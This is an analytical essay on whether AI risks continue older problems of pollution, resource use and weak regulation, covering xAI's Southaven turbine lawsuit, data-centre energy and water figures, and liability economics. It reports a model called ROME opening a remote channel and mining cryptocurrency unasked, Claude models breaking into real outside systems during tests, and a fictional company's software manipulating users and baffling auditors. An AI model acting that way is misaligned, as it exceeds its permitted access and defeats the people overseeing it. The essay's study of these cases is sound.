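# Are AI Risks Continuous with Pollution, Resource Depletion and Weak Regulation?

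## What would it mean for AI risks to be continuous with older ones?

Risks from artificial intelligence (AI) range from air pollution around data centres to systems that act against their developers' wishes. Some researchers regard most of these risks, at least in the near term, as extensions of existing problems in industrial societies: companies that shift harm onto other people, strained resources, and regulators who act late or come to serve the industry they oversee. Others answer that AI systems also fail in ways that no earlier technology did, and that remedies built for older harms will not work. The word "continuous" covers several claims, and a person can accept one and reject the rest. Two recent cases help to distinguish these claims.

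In Southaven, Mississippi, the AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, runs gas turbines to power a data centre across the state line in Memphis. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act. It alleges that at least 27 turbines lack permits and could emit roughly 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, according to Stan (2026) in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, cites regulators' emails for the higher figure of 59. On October 30 a federal judge let the suit go ahead, but she has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

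The other case happened on Alibaba's cloud servers, where a team was training an AI model called ROME. A firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training machines. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper, reports that the engineers first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder, then matched the times of the alerts against their training logs and found that the traffic came from the model. While working on its assigned tasks, ROME had opened a remote-access channel to an outside address and used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do these things, and its tasks didn't require them.

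An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as text, predictions or code. Most models today learn how to do this from data, without a programmer writing out the rules. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An AI agent is a system that acts in the world with limited human oversight, running programs, looking at the results and choosing its next step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as an AI's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, where the humans may be developers, users or society as a whole. If society's values set the standard, a chatbot that squeezes money out of lonely customers exactly as its owner wishes could count as misaligned, and the term would cover a good deal of ordinary corporate misconduct.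 The dispute over continuity concerns a narrower sense, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developer or user intended. ROME fits this narrower sense, but the turbines do not, because they did what xAI wanted.

### Same cause, same harm, same remedy

An AI risk can be continuous with older ones in three senses. It may have the same cause, as when a firm saves money by letting its neighbours breathe its exhaust. It may do the same harm, such as lung disease or theft. Or the same remedy may work, such as a permit, a lawsuit or a firewall. The Southaven turbines look continuous in all three senses, though least clearly in the remedy. Mississippi's environmental regulator had told xAI that the turbines needed no permit because each sat on a trailer and would stay less than twelve months, and it took a private lawsuit to apply the old law.

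ROME did the same kind of harm as older wrongdoing, but the cause was different because no criminal was behind it. For years, criminals have hijacked other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and ROME likewise used up computing time, raised bills and weakened the network's security. A standard firewall detected the activity, so part of the old remedy worked. The rest of the response was new, since the team then built training examples meant to teach the model to avoid such conduct.

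The usual remedy can also fail even when a risk has a familiar cause. Suppose a developer hurries to match a rival and releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, with poor safeguards. Companies have long rushed out products for the same reason. A car maker that did so could recall its cars, but Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release and that its safeguards are easier to remove.

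An old remedy can also work against an unfamiliar cause. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security exercises, after being told that they had no internet access. Anthropic attributes much of the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that the systems were real. Few safety engineers have had to deal with equipment that reasons this way. Yet Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as planned, and isolating hazardous equipment is a very old precaution. The company still wants models that behave well when isolation fails.

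So evidence for one of these claims is not by itself evidence for another. A historian might show that AI companies cut corners as oil companies did without showing that the laws that restrained oil companies would also restrain AI companies.

Whether a risk seems continuous with older ones also depends on how coarsely one describes it. "One party benefited and another was harmed" fits nearly every harm on record, while a sufficiently exact description of what ROME did fits almost nothing that came before it. A more useful, practical test is whether people who knew the older problem would have looked in the right place and had a tool that worked. The ROME team had a tool that worked but looked first in the wrong place. A continuous risk can still be large. Governments have not solved climate change, even though its causes are well understood and its remedies are known.

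Each of these claims could be true whether change is fast or slow. Market panics are an old harm, but in the Flash Crash of 2010 American share prices plunged within minutes, faster than any human could respond. Automated trading probably played a part, and new curbs on trading came only afterwards. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues describe a slower scenario called passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. That could take years and would have few clear precedents. The speed of a change is irrelevant to whether its causes are old, but it does affect whether old remedies work, because courts and regulators need time to adapt them.

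### Accidents, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s most analysts sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse is harm by a person who uses AI for unethical ends, such as forging a video of a politician. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both labels direct attention to the last step in a long causal chain. They proposed adding a structural perspective. In a structural risk, harm comes from how a technology shifts incentives and relations among actors, not from any single accident or misuse.

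Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped bring about a war that grew largely out of defensive moves and uncertainty. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. To tell a structural cause from the other kinds, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask what would have had to change to prevent the harm. Sometimes a more careful engineer or the absence of one malicious person would have been enough. In other cases the danger would have been much the same whoever was in charge. It is then more useful to ask how the situation became dangerous than what triggered the harm, just as it is more useful to ask how a slope became steep enough for an avalanche than what set the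 avalanche off.

On this account, AI and its surroundings affect each other. If AI improved data analysis enough for one nuclear power to find another's hidden missiles and submarines, the threatened state would have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. The surroundings can also make AI dangerous. In early 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman after engineers had switched off its emergency brake. Commentators blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later established that the car had detected her early enough for the brake to prevent the crash. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

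This was a step towards the continuity claim because it traced an AI accident to pressures that are not specific to AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also looked to old remedies (legislatures, courts and liability law) and named a familiar obstacle, which is that regulators tend to lack money and competence. They wanted historians and social scientists to join the machine-learning engineers, and their grounds for hope included the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that curbed ozone-destroying chemicals.

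The nuclear example, though, concerns a pressure that AI itself would create. A structural explanation also explains only part of a case like ROME. At Uber, people decided to disable the brake, and their incentives explain the decision. Commercial pressure might likewise explain why a company trains agents on machines that can reach the outside world, but not why the agent began to mine cryptocurrency.

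Bengio and colleagues use an altered form of this division, sorting the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks are those that follow from widespread deployment, such as lost jobs or weakened human judgement. This category covers only half of the structural perspective. The other half, the pressure on developers to put speed before safety, appears in their discussion of why the risks are hard to manage. They also consider only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, which helps explain why smog is not one of their categories.

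### Old and new risks in one catalogue

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a broader list from a project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), puts the two opening cases almost side by side. It sorts 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify the dangers of AI into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Competitive dynamics, governance failure and environmental harm are subdomains 6.4 to 6.6, and misalignment comes next as 7.1, under the name "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Domain 6 covers socioeconomic and environmental harm, and domain 7 covers the safety and failures of AI systems. Each domain appears in more than three quarters of the documents, so most people who draw up such lists evidently see no need to choose between the two kinds of risk.

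The repository also classifies risks by cause, attributing 42% to AI systems and 38% to human decisions, with the remainder mixed or unclear. These percentages count entries in other people's lists, and the repository does not rate how likely or severe any risk is, so they don't show how much of AI risk is new. A risk caused by AI can also be an old one. If a system turns down loan applicants because it learned from decades of biased lending, someone classifying the risk could fairly list the AI as the cause, although the injustice is much older than the software. Slattery and colleagues say that assigning each risk to humans or to AI simplifies matters, since many risks arise from the interaction of the two.

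### From "near-term" and "long-term" to "normal technology"

An earlier dispute divided AI risks by when they would arise. One group of researchers studied existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, and for AI they mostly had in mind hypothetical systems at or above human level. Another group studied bias, surveillance and other harms of systems already in use. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) described two bodies of work that rarely engaged with each other. It tried to connect them through the idea of a risk factor, a condition that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. The usual example is war between great powers. The paper argued that AI's effects on political power and the spread of information could also be risk factors, even without human-level AI.

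The dispute became public in 2023, after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, called for a pause in work on the most advanced AI systems. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, reported that year that the Distributed AI Research Institute had replied that attention should go to the "very real and very present exploitative practices" of AI companies. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Hinton held that uncontrollable AI was also an urgent problem. Just Security suggested ordinary regulation for old problems that AI makes worse, and safety research by developers for the danger of losing control of AI.

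The labels "near-term" and "long-term" have become less useful. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen define near-term AI as any AI that already exists or has a clear path to deployment. ROME fits that definition, but it did the sort of thing that worried people focused on long-term risks.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI "normal technology," by which they mean a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that people can and should keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect its effects to take decades because firms and institutions change slowly. They also expect its harms to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies. They offer this view as a description of present AI, a prediction and a prescription, so a critic may accept the description and still doubt the prediction.

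People who hold the opposing view accept most of the history but deny that it settles the question. Developers have to test a frontier model after training it to find out what they have made. According to Bengio and colleagues, new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, the inner workings of models remain poorly understood, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. Governments inspect drugs and aircraft before sale on the assumption that they will behave the same way afterwards. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently in tests than on the road, but engineers had programmed them to. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the Claude incidents.

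Other evidence fits either view. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that safety evaluations, incident statistics and expert assessments all point to growing real-world pressure from frontier AI risks. But old harms can also grow, and the incident records it draws on describe the damage as familiar kinds of harm, to rights, physical safety and economic assets.

Narayanan and Kapoor both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, so they share some common ground with the other side. The two sides disagree most about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Yudkowsky expects that the first failure to control such a system would be the last, so people could not learn from accidents, which is how most industries became safer. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual notion of superintelligence incoherent, and warn that drastic measures based on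 it would themselves do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

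## Are AI's pollution and resource use an old problem on a larger scale?

The case for continuity is easiest to make for what AI consumes. Mines, chip factories, power stations and scrapyards existed long before AI, and people living near them already bore part of the harm they caused. AI could still change the scale of the damage, which differs greatly between stages of the supply chain.

### From the mine to the scrapyard

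*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an assessment from the German Informatics Society, lists the materials in a standard server. About 12 of the server's 15.8 kilograms are iron and related metals. It also contains 1.4 kilograms of aluminium, a kilogram of copper, 60 grams of tin, and a few grams or less of gold, tantalum and rare earths. A million such servers would contain about 1,000 tonnes of copper, while the world's mines produce more than 20 million tonnes a year. AI servers need more copper for cooling and heavier currents, but manufacturers keep the designs secret, so there is no reliable total for AI.

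Mines and refineries have long damaged their surroundings, sometimes severely. Refining aluminium ore leaves a caustic red mud, which burst from a storage pond at Ajka in Hungary in 2010. Tin mining has harmed coral reefs in the Indonesian province of Bangka Belitung.

Chip factories process silicon wafers in more than 1,000 steps, using about 300 chemicals. The fluorinated gases they use for etching warm the climate far more than carbon dioxide does, and account for up to 80–90% of a factory's direct emissions. A large factory can use 38 million litres of water a day. Estimates for the whole chip industry range from 200 to 450 billion litres a year, at most about 0.01% of the fresh water that people withdraw worldwide. AI chips account for only part of that use.

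Manufacturing and transporting each of Google's AI chips emits the equivalent of 208 to 585 kilograms of carbon dioxide, according to the company's own analysis, and manufacturing emissions per chip nearly doubled between a 2020 design and a 2024 design. The French developer Mistral attributes 11% of the emissions of its Large 2 model to making the hardware. Constructing the buildings contributes less, under 5% of emissions in Google's analysis and under 1% in Mistral's, though a very large site can cover several square kilometres.

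Electricity is the largest item in AI's resource use. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts all data centres' electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it projects 950 TWh for 2030, around 3% of world demand. The share in 2024 was about 1.5%, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). Data centres' demand grew by 17% in 2025 and the world's by 3%, so the share that year must have been about 1.7%. These figures include ordinary computing such as email and video streaming. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that industry, household appliances and commercial buildings remained the main sources of growth in electricity demand in 2025. The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes by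 2035, about 2% of the power sector's total.

These shares are modest worldwide but high in some areas, because data centres cluster together, which strains the grids around them. The largest data centre under construction is 20 times the size of a typical large one, according to slides from the IEA (2025).

Data centres also use water for cooling, and so do many of the power stations that supply them. Estimates vary widely because some count only the water used on site. Google reports 0.26 millilitres, about five drops, for a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant. Mistral, which includes indirect use, reports 45 millilitres for a reply of a few hundred words. Schön and colleagues cite a 2023 projection that AI will withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres a year worldwide by 2027. That is around half of what the United Kingdom uses but less than 0.2% of the world's withdrawals, and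 power stations return much of the water they withdraw. Microsoft reported 6.4 million cubic metres for 2022, up 34% in a year. As with electricity, local effects can be much larger than these shares suggest. Schön and colleagues point to fieldwork in rural communities that faced water shortages after data centres arrived.

The last stage is waste. Generative AI could add between 1.2 and 5 million tonnes of discarded electronics from 2020 to 2030. The world discards 62 million tonnes every year, so the upper figure is less than 1% of the total over that period. Recyclers formally collect only about a fifth of electronic waste, and that share is falling. Data centre operators often replace servers that still work, and some shred them to protect the data.

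### Why greater efficiency has not cut the total

AI's total energy use is the energy per task multiplied by the number of tasks. If engineers make each task ten times more efficient and people then run thirty times as many, the total triples. When greater efficiency leads to more use, economists call the increase the rebound effect. William Jevons described it in 1865, after more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

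AI's recent energy use resembles this example. According to the IEA, the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year, yet the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. That would mean roughly fifteen times as much AI work in one year, measured in tasks of the earlier kind. Major providers reported three times as many active users, so work per user would have risen about fivefold. This calculation is rough because these data centres also train models.

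Much of the growth comes from tasks that use more energy. OpenAI reports that people send ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day. If each one used 0.24 watt-hours, Google's figure for a median Gemini prompt, they would consume about 0.2 TWh a year, less than a thousandth of what data centres use. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and Schön and colleagues cite tests in which long prompts to these models took more than 33 watt-hours each. If every ChatGPT prompt used that much, the total would be about 30 TWh a year, or 6% of all data centre use. Video generation and AI agents can also use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply.

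Only part of this growth is a rebound in the strict sense. People also use AI more because it has become more capable, and they might have done so even if each task had stayed as expensive as before. Meta has reported that its efficiency gains encouraged new uses of AI and that its total demand kept rising, but such reports don't separate the effect of efficiency from that of capability. Shortages are also holding demand down for now. The IEA has kept its projection for 2030 close to the one it made in 2025, despite booming investment, because gas turbines, transformers and memory chips are scarce.

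### The gas turbines around Memphis

Some American data centre developers are building their own gas-fired power plants because connecting to the grid is slow. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. That is equivalent to about 30 to 55 plants the size of xAI's in Southaven, which had a capacity of at least 495 megawatts when the NAACP sued.

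Southaven was xAI's second dispute of this kind. According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), the company had already run turbines without permits at its first Memphis data centre, and residents of Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood, had fought them. The state regulator told xAI in a letter dated July 29, 2025 that it needed no permit for Southaven, and the first three turbines were on the site by August 1. The plan grew from 16 turbines to 18 within a month, and to 27 by December.

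Under the federal Clean Air Act, anyone building a plant that could emit 250 tons or more a year of a regulated pollutant must get a permit first. The applicant has to show by modelling that the plant won't push local air pollution past federal limits. The public can comment, and the plant must use the best available pollution controls. There was no permit at Southaven, so none of these steps took place.

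The 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides in the NAACP's estimate are nearly seven times the threshold. The complaint also lists about 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. These figures are what the turbines could release, and actual emissions may be lower. xAI put catalytic equipment that removes nitrogen oxides on the 14 smaller turbines, but the other 13 had only water injection. The number of turbines has since grown to 57, according to court filings cited in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). By November, the alleged emissions exceeded 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

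The plant adds little to the millions of tons of nitrogen oxides that Americans emit each year, but the NAACP believes it is probably the largest industrial source around Memphis. Earthjustice, whose lawyers represent the NAACP, reports in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* that homes stand half a mile away and an elementary school a mile away. Before xAI arrived, monitors in the area had already recorded ozone above the federal standard for several years, and the number of high-ozone days had been rising since 2019.

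The main legal question is whether a turbine on a trailer is a "mobile source", like a truck. Federal rules define a stationary turbine as one that does not propel itself while working, and which may "be mounted on a vehicle for portability". xAI's turbines also stand on concrete pads. A second question is whether temporary use exempts the turbines from needing a permit. Route Fifty reports that Mississippi lets mobile generators run for less than a year without one, but the NAACP replies that none of the fifteen exemptions in the state's rules covers temporary use.

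The federal government took the company's side. In June 2026, in *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed for good. *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit* reports the department's argument that citizens cannot sue for relief that government enforcers have chosen to forgo. *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the Defense Department called the data centre critical to national security. In July the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also backed the motion, according to *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026). Yet Earthjustice says the EPA had itself ruled that turbines like these need permits before they run.

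The court rejected the government's attempt on October 19. On October 30, Judge Debra Brown let the suit go ahead. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources under the rules that apply in Mississippi, Stan reports, and that the state regulator's opinion does not bind the court. She also rejected xAI's argument that the law allowing citizens to sue polluters is unconstitutional. Before these rulings, the law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* that a win for the plaintiffs would confirm that private enforcement can go ahead even when a state agency has approved the polluter's conduct.

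The NAACP wants xAI to stop running the turbines until it has permits and better equipment for limiting their emissions. It is also asking the court to fine the company as much as $124,426 per violation per day, which would come to about $45 million for a violation that lasted a year. Mississippi has meanwhile approved permits for permanent turbines on the site. Neighbours have brought a separate class action over the noise, which they say disrupts their sleep and lowers the value of their homes. xAI and SpaceX want the court to throw out several of the class action's claims, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

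### AI's effects on other industries

An AI system that helps an oil company find and extract more oil could harm the climate more through that oil than through the electricity it uses. Schön and colleagues devote most of their assessment to such effects. They define systemic environmental risks as large-scale harms that come mainly from building AI into other parts of society and the economy, and less from AI's own use of resources. They say these harms can spread from one sector to another and may be irreversible.

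Their explanation starts with four conditions that reinforce one another. A few firms control the technology and use their influence to weaken regulation. Weak regulation makes it profitable to pass environmental costs on to others. Competition for those profits gives firms a reason to hide the costs, and this secrecy leaves outsiders dependent on the same firms for information. Under these conditions, rebound effects can spread through the economy, and so can lock-in, where past investment makes a cleaner alternative too expensive to adopt.

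Schön and colleagues illustrate this with three industries. One oil and gas expert feared that AI would keep oil companies competitive for longer, as fracking did by opening up previously unreachable reservoirs. The expert had also seen data centre operators ask for direct gas connections, which would make them large customers of an industry that AI was helping to expand. In farming, AI tools built around large industrial farms may encourage farmers to grow a single crop over wide areas. In waste management, customers choose how to balance sorting robots' speed against accuracy, and poor sorting can leave plastic in compost that people spread on land.

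The evidence for all this is thin. Schön and colleagues interviewed six people, two for each industry, and describe the cases as illustrations. One author selected the literature, without a systematic procedure. They don't estimate how much extra oil AI has helped to extract or how much habitat has been lost because of AI, partly because of secrecy. The oil and gas expert said that outsiders see little beyond promotional videos and the occasional report based on interviews. The findings are a good reason to investigate these effects, but they don't establish that the effects already exceed the direct ones.

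Most of the mechanisms aren't new either. Lobbying, lock-in and the rebound effect all appeared with earlier technologies, and Schön and colleagues accept that many technologies carry systemic environmental risks. They argue that AI is especially likely to create them because it spreads quickly across many sectors, is hard to inspect, and often relies on a few shared models.

### Could AI save more energy than it uses?

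AI can also help the environment through its effects on other industries. It can adjust factory processes to waste less heat, warn of failing transformers, and help grid operators carry more power over existing lines. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses like these could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of the energy that the world's final consumers use. That is equivalent to about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times the electricity that the IEA expects data centres to consume in 2030. If AI achieved those savings, its own electricity use would seem justified.

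However, data centres are already using power, while the savings depend on removing obstacles to the wider use of AI. Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills. Data are also scarce, since open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption.

Economic growth could also offset the savings. The IEA calculates that if AI speeds up the economy, world energy demand in 2035 could be 1–4% higher than it otherwise would be. That increase is about as large as the possible 3% saving, so overall demand could rise or fall. Emissions have risen even at Google and Microsoft, which have had early access to the best AI and strong reasons to cut their energy bills. Google's emissions in 2024 were 51% above their 2019 level, and Microsoft has reported a 29% rise since 2020, largely because of its AI infrastructure.

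The IEA concludes that energy policy and technology will affect demand much more than any growth AI brings. A carbon price or an efficiency standard would turn some of AI's efficiency gains into lower emissions. Without one, a factory that saves energy may produce more.

### Does existing law cover the damage?

AI's environmental harms have familiar causes, since firms are using cheap resources quickly and leaving others to bear part of the consequences. Asthma, smog, polluted water and a warmer climate are familiar problems too. The remedies are harder to judge, because most of the relevant laws already exist but have not always worked.

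Air pollution law had detailed rules that applied to Southaven, including rules for turbines on vehicles. The law fell short because the state regulator interpreted an exemption broadly and the federal government opposed the only people trying to enforce the rule. The legal process was also slow. The turbines began to arrive three days after the regulator's letter. The exemption was meant for stays of less than twelve months, but fifteen months passed before a judge ruled on it.

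Other laws also have gaps. A data centre needs water like any other business and either buys it from a utility or holds its own right to pump, but a supplier may agree to serve it without considering what would happen in a drought. American federal law requires an environmental review when a federal agency makes a decision, such as granting money or land, so a private company building on private land may never trigger one. The European Union requires larger data centres to report their energy and water use, but during the final negotiations on its AI Act, lawmakers weakened environmental provisions that the European Parliament had proposed. The IEA still wants technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically. It also recommends other conventional tools, such as tariffs that make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need, and faster connections for those that agree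 to reduce their load when power is short.

Little about the physical damage looks new apart from its speed and concentration. Unlike ordinary data centres, AI data centres can have repeated swings in power demand of more than half the site's capacity within a second. But steelmakers' arc furnaces have disturbed grids in a similar way for decades, and batteries can smooth out the swings.

A stronger candidate is the risk that many industries will come to depend on the same few models, so that one flaw causes environmental damage in all of them at once. Schön and colleagues raise this possibility, but their interviews on waste sorting suggest it is still some way off in that industry. One expert's model failed when the team tried it at a second facility nearby. Another expert's company tried to build a single model for every kind of waste, but changed its strategy because the work was so costly.

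## Do AI companies face the same incentives as polluting industries?

People in Southaven who breathe the exhaust from xAI's turbines are not compensated and had no say in the decision to run them. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. An AI company could impose a similar harm by spending too little on safety, since it gains from an early release while other people bear part of the damage if the system fails. A simple model makes this argument precise and helps show where AI risk differs from pollution.

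### How much safety would a company buy?

Suppose a developer spends an amount s on safety before it releases an AI system. Without any spending, the chance of a serious accident is p0. Each extra amount a cuts the remaining chance by the same proportion, about 63%, so after the firm has spent s the chance is p0·e^(−s/a). An accident does damage D, and the firm pays a share L of it. L is below 1 if, for example, courts can trace only some accidents to the firm responsible. The firm chooses s to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

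s + L·p0·e^(−s/a)·D

An extra dollar of safety reduces the firm's expected payments by (L·p0·D/a)·e^(−s/a) dollars. The firm goes on spending until this saving has fallen to exactly one dollar, which happens at

s = a·ln(L·p0·D/a)

The remaining chance of an accident is then a/(L·D). If L·p0·D is smaller than a, even the first dollar spent saves less than a dollar, so the firm spends nothing.

With illustrative values of p0 = 10%, a = $100 million and D = $10 billion, a firm that must pay for all the damage spends $230 million on safety and leaves a 1% chance of an accident. A firm that must pay for only a fifth of the damage spends $69 million and leaves a 5% chance. The expected damage, which is the chance multiplied by the loss, rises from $100 million to $500 million. The firm's own expected payment for damage is $100 million in both cases, so other people bear the whole increase. A firm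 that expects to pay for less than a tenth of the damage spends nothing on safety, and the chance stays at 10%.

Nobody in this model wants an accident, and the model would apply equally well to a boiler or a chemical plant. If it describes AI companies correctly, careless AI development has the same cause as carelessness in older industries, and lawmakers could correct it the same way, by making firms pay for more of the harm they do.

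### Damage that no company could pay for

That correction weakens when the damage exceeds everything the firm owns. Suppose D is $1 trillion and the firm is worth $50 billion. Bankruptcy limits its loss to $50 billion, so even under full liability it behaves as if it owed only a twentieth of the damage. It spends $391 million on safety and leaves a 0.2% chance of an accident. If it counted all the damage, it would spend $691 million and leave a 0.01% chance. Spending $300 million less adds $1.9 billion to the expected damage. Legal economists call such a firm judgment-proof, and small companies that handle dangerous chemicals can be in the same position.

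Some AI company leaders take losses approaching this size seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The largest developers could pay more than the example assumes (Google's parent company is worth well over $1 trillion), but a smaller company could not.

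Liability also depends on someone surviving to make a claim. A court can order a company to pay for a ruined harvest or to compensate the family of someone who has died. If an accident killed everyone, there would be no claimants and no court, so L would be zero under any statute. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore weakest for the worst outcomes. Pollution can also do permanent harm, as when a species dies out, but most pollution cases leave many people able to sue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that liability should stay but can't ensure safety by itself.

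AI risk is also harder to measure than pollution. The NAACP could estimate how many tons of nitrogen oxides the Southaven turbines might emit, and an inspector could check the figure with instruments. No existing instrument measures p0 for an AI system. In the model, each additional $100 million also cuts risk by the same proportion. That is a reasonable approximation for sprinklers and relief valves, which engineers understand. If researchers don't yet know how to control a very capable system, extra spending may reduce the risk very little, and waiting may be the only effective precaution.

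### Indifference and honest mistakes

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) classify the ways AI could harm whole societies according to who is accountable. They first ask whether any single group, such as a company, is mainly responsible for the technology. If none is, they call this diffusion of responsibility. They illustrate it with the Flash Crash of 2010 and an invented story about a web of automated companies that people can no longer shut down.

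If one group is responsible, Critch and Russell classify the case by what the group expected and intended. The case is "bigger than expected" if the group expected little effect on society, as with a research prototype that someone else puts to another use. It is "worse than expected" if the group expected a large effect and thought it would be good. It is "willful indifference" if the group foresaw a substantial risk but didn't intend any harm. The two remaining types cover deliberate harm by criminals and by states.

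AI most closely resembles older industries in cases of willful indifference, which Critch and Russell describe as allowing widespread harm as a side effect of pursuing a goal such as profit or influence. The harms they list are pollution, resource depletion, mental illness, misinformation and injustice. *TASRA* illustrates this with a story about a fictional company, X-corp, whose software automatically tries out changes to its product and keeps the ones that attract more users. The software learns to make users cause problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy. One employee gets an outside group to audit the company, but the auditors can't work out what the software is doing. They find no fault, and X-corp continues as before.

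The employees' part of this story could have happened at a chemical company, but the auditors' part would have gone somewhat differently there, because a chemist can test a river without the factory's help. Critch and Russell therefore recommend systems whose decisions people can understand, and rules that require companies to examine their products' effects on the public.

Critch and Russell's types also show which failures a higher L would correct. Making an indifferent firm pay changes what it does because it already knows the danger, but a firm that honestly misjudges the danger may not respond. Suppose a company will have to pay for all the harm, but believes an accident would cost $1 billion when it would really cost $10 billion. With the numbers above, it spends nothing on safety, just as it would if it knew the true cost but expected to pay only a tenth of it. Misalignment isn't a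 separate type. Critch and Russell discuss it mainly among the cases that turn out worse than expected, where the system learned harmful behaviour that the company didn't design.

The label "indifference" fits some developers poorly. Amodei publicly describes serious risks from the technology that Anthropic builds. If one of Anthropic's models accidentally did great harm, a strict reading of the questions would classify the case as willful indifference, because the company had foreseen a substantial risk and intended no harm. The questions have no separate category for a company that foresees a danger and works to prevent it, but does less than outsiders would want. The externality model describes such a company better, since it allows for a firm that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on safety and still spends too little.

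### Why competition makes the problem worse

Now suppose the firm has a competitor, and every dollar it spends on safety also loses it a dollar of business because the competitor launches first. This doubles the effective price of safety. A firm that pays for all of the $10 billion in damage now spends $161 million on safety instead of $230 million, and the chance of an accident rises from 1% to 2%. A firm that pays for only a fifth of the damage stops spending on safety altogether, and the chance rises from 5% to 10%. In this race to the bottom, a company that would prefer to be careful cuts its precautions because it would otherwise lose customers to its competitors.

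Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, point out that such races have been very common. Their examples include American steamboats, meatpacking and mining in the 19th and early 20th centuries. Passengers couldn't judge the state of a boiler, and shoppers couldn't tell how a sausage had been made, so careful operators got little reward. In their account, the race ends once regulators make companies bear the costs of poor safety, through inspections, liability or labels that let customers compare.

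The history supports them, but it also shows how long effective regulation can take. Congress passed a weak steamboat law in 1838, and boilers kept exploding. In 1852 it added pressure tests and licences for engineers. The United States created a Bureau of Mines in 1910, but federal inspectors had no right to enter a coal mine until 1941, and mandatory fines came only in 1969. In both industries many people died before the rules became strong enough, but society survived and could still strengthen them.

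Self-driving cars are a more encouraging precedent. Waymo was cautious and now leads, while Cruise and Uber had worse safety records and left the business. Narayanan and Kapoor think Cruise and Uber left partly because they were careless, and that the threat of regulators withdrawing a company's licence contributed. They accept that social media went differently. When a car hits someone, it is clear whose car it was, but researchers still argue over whether recommendation algorithms have harmed teenagers. In the model's terms, L is high for the car maker and low for the social media company.

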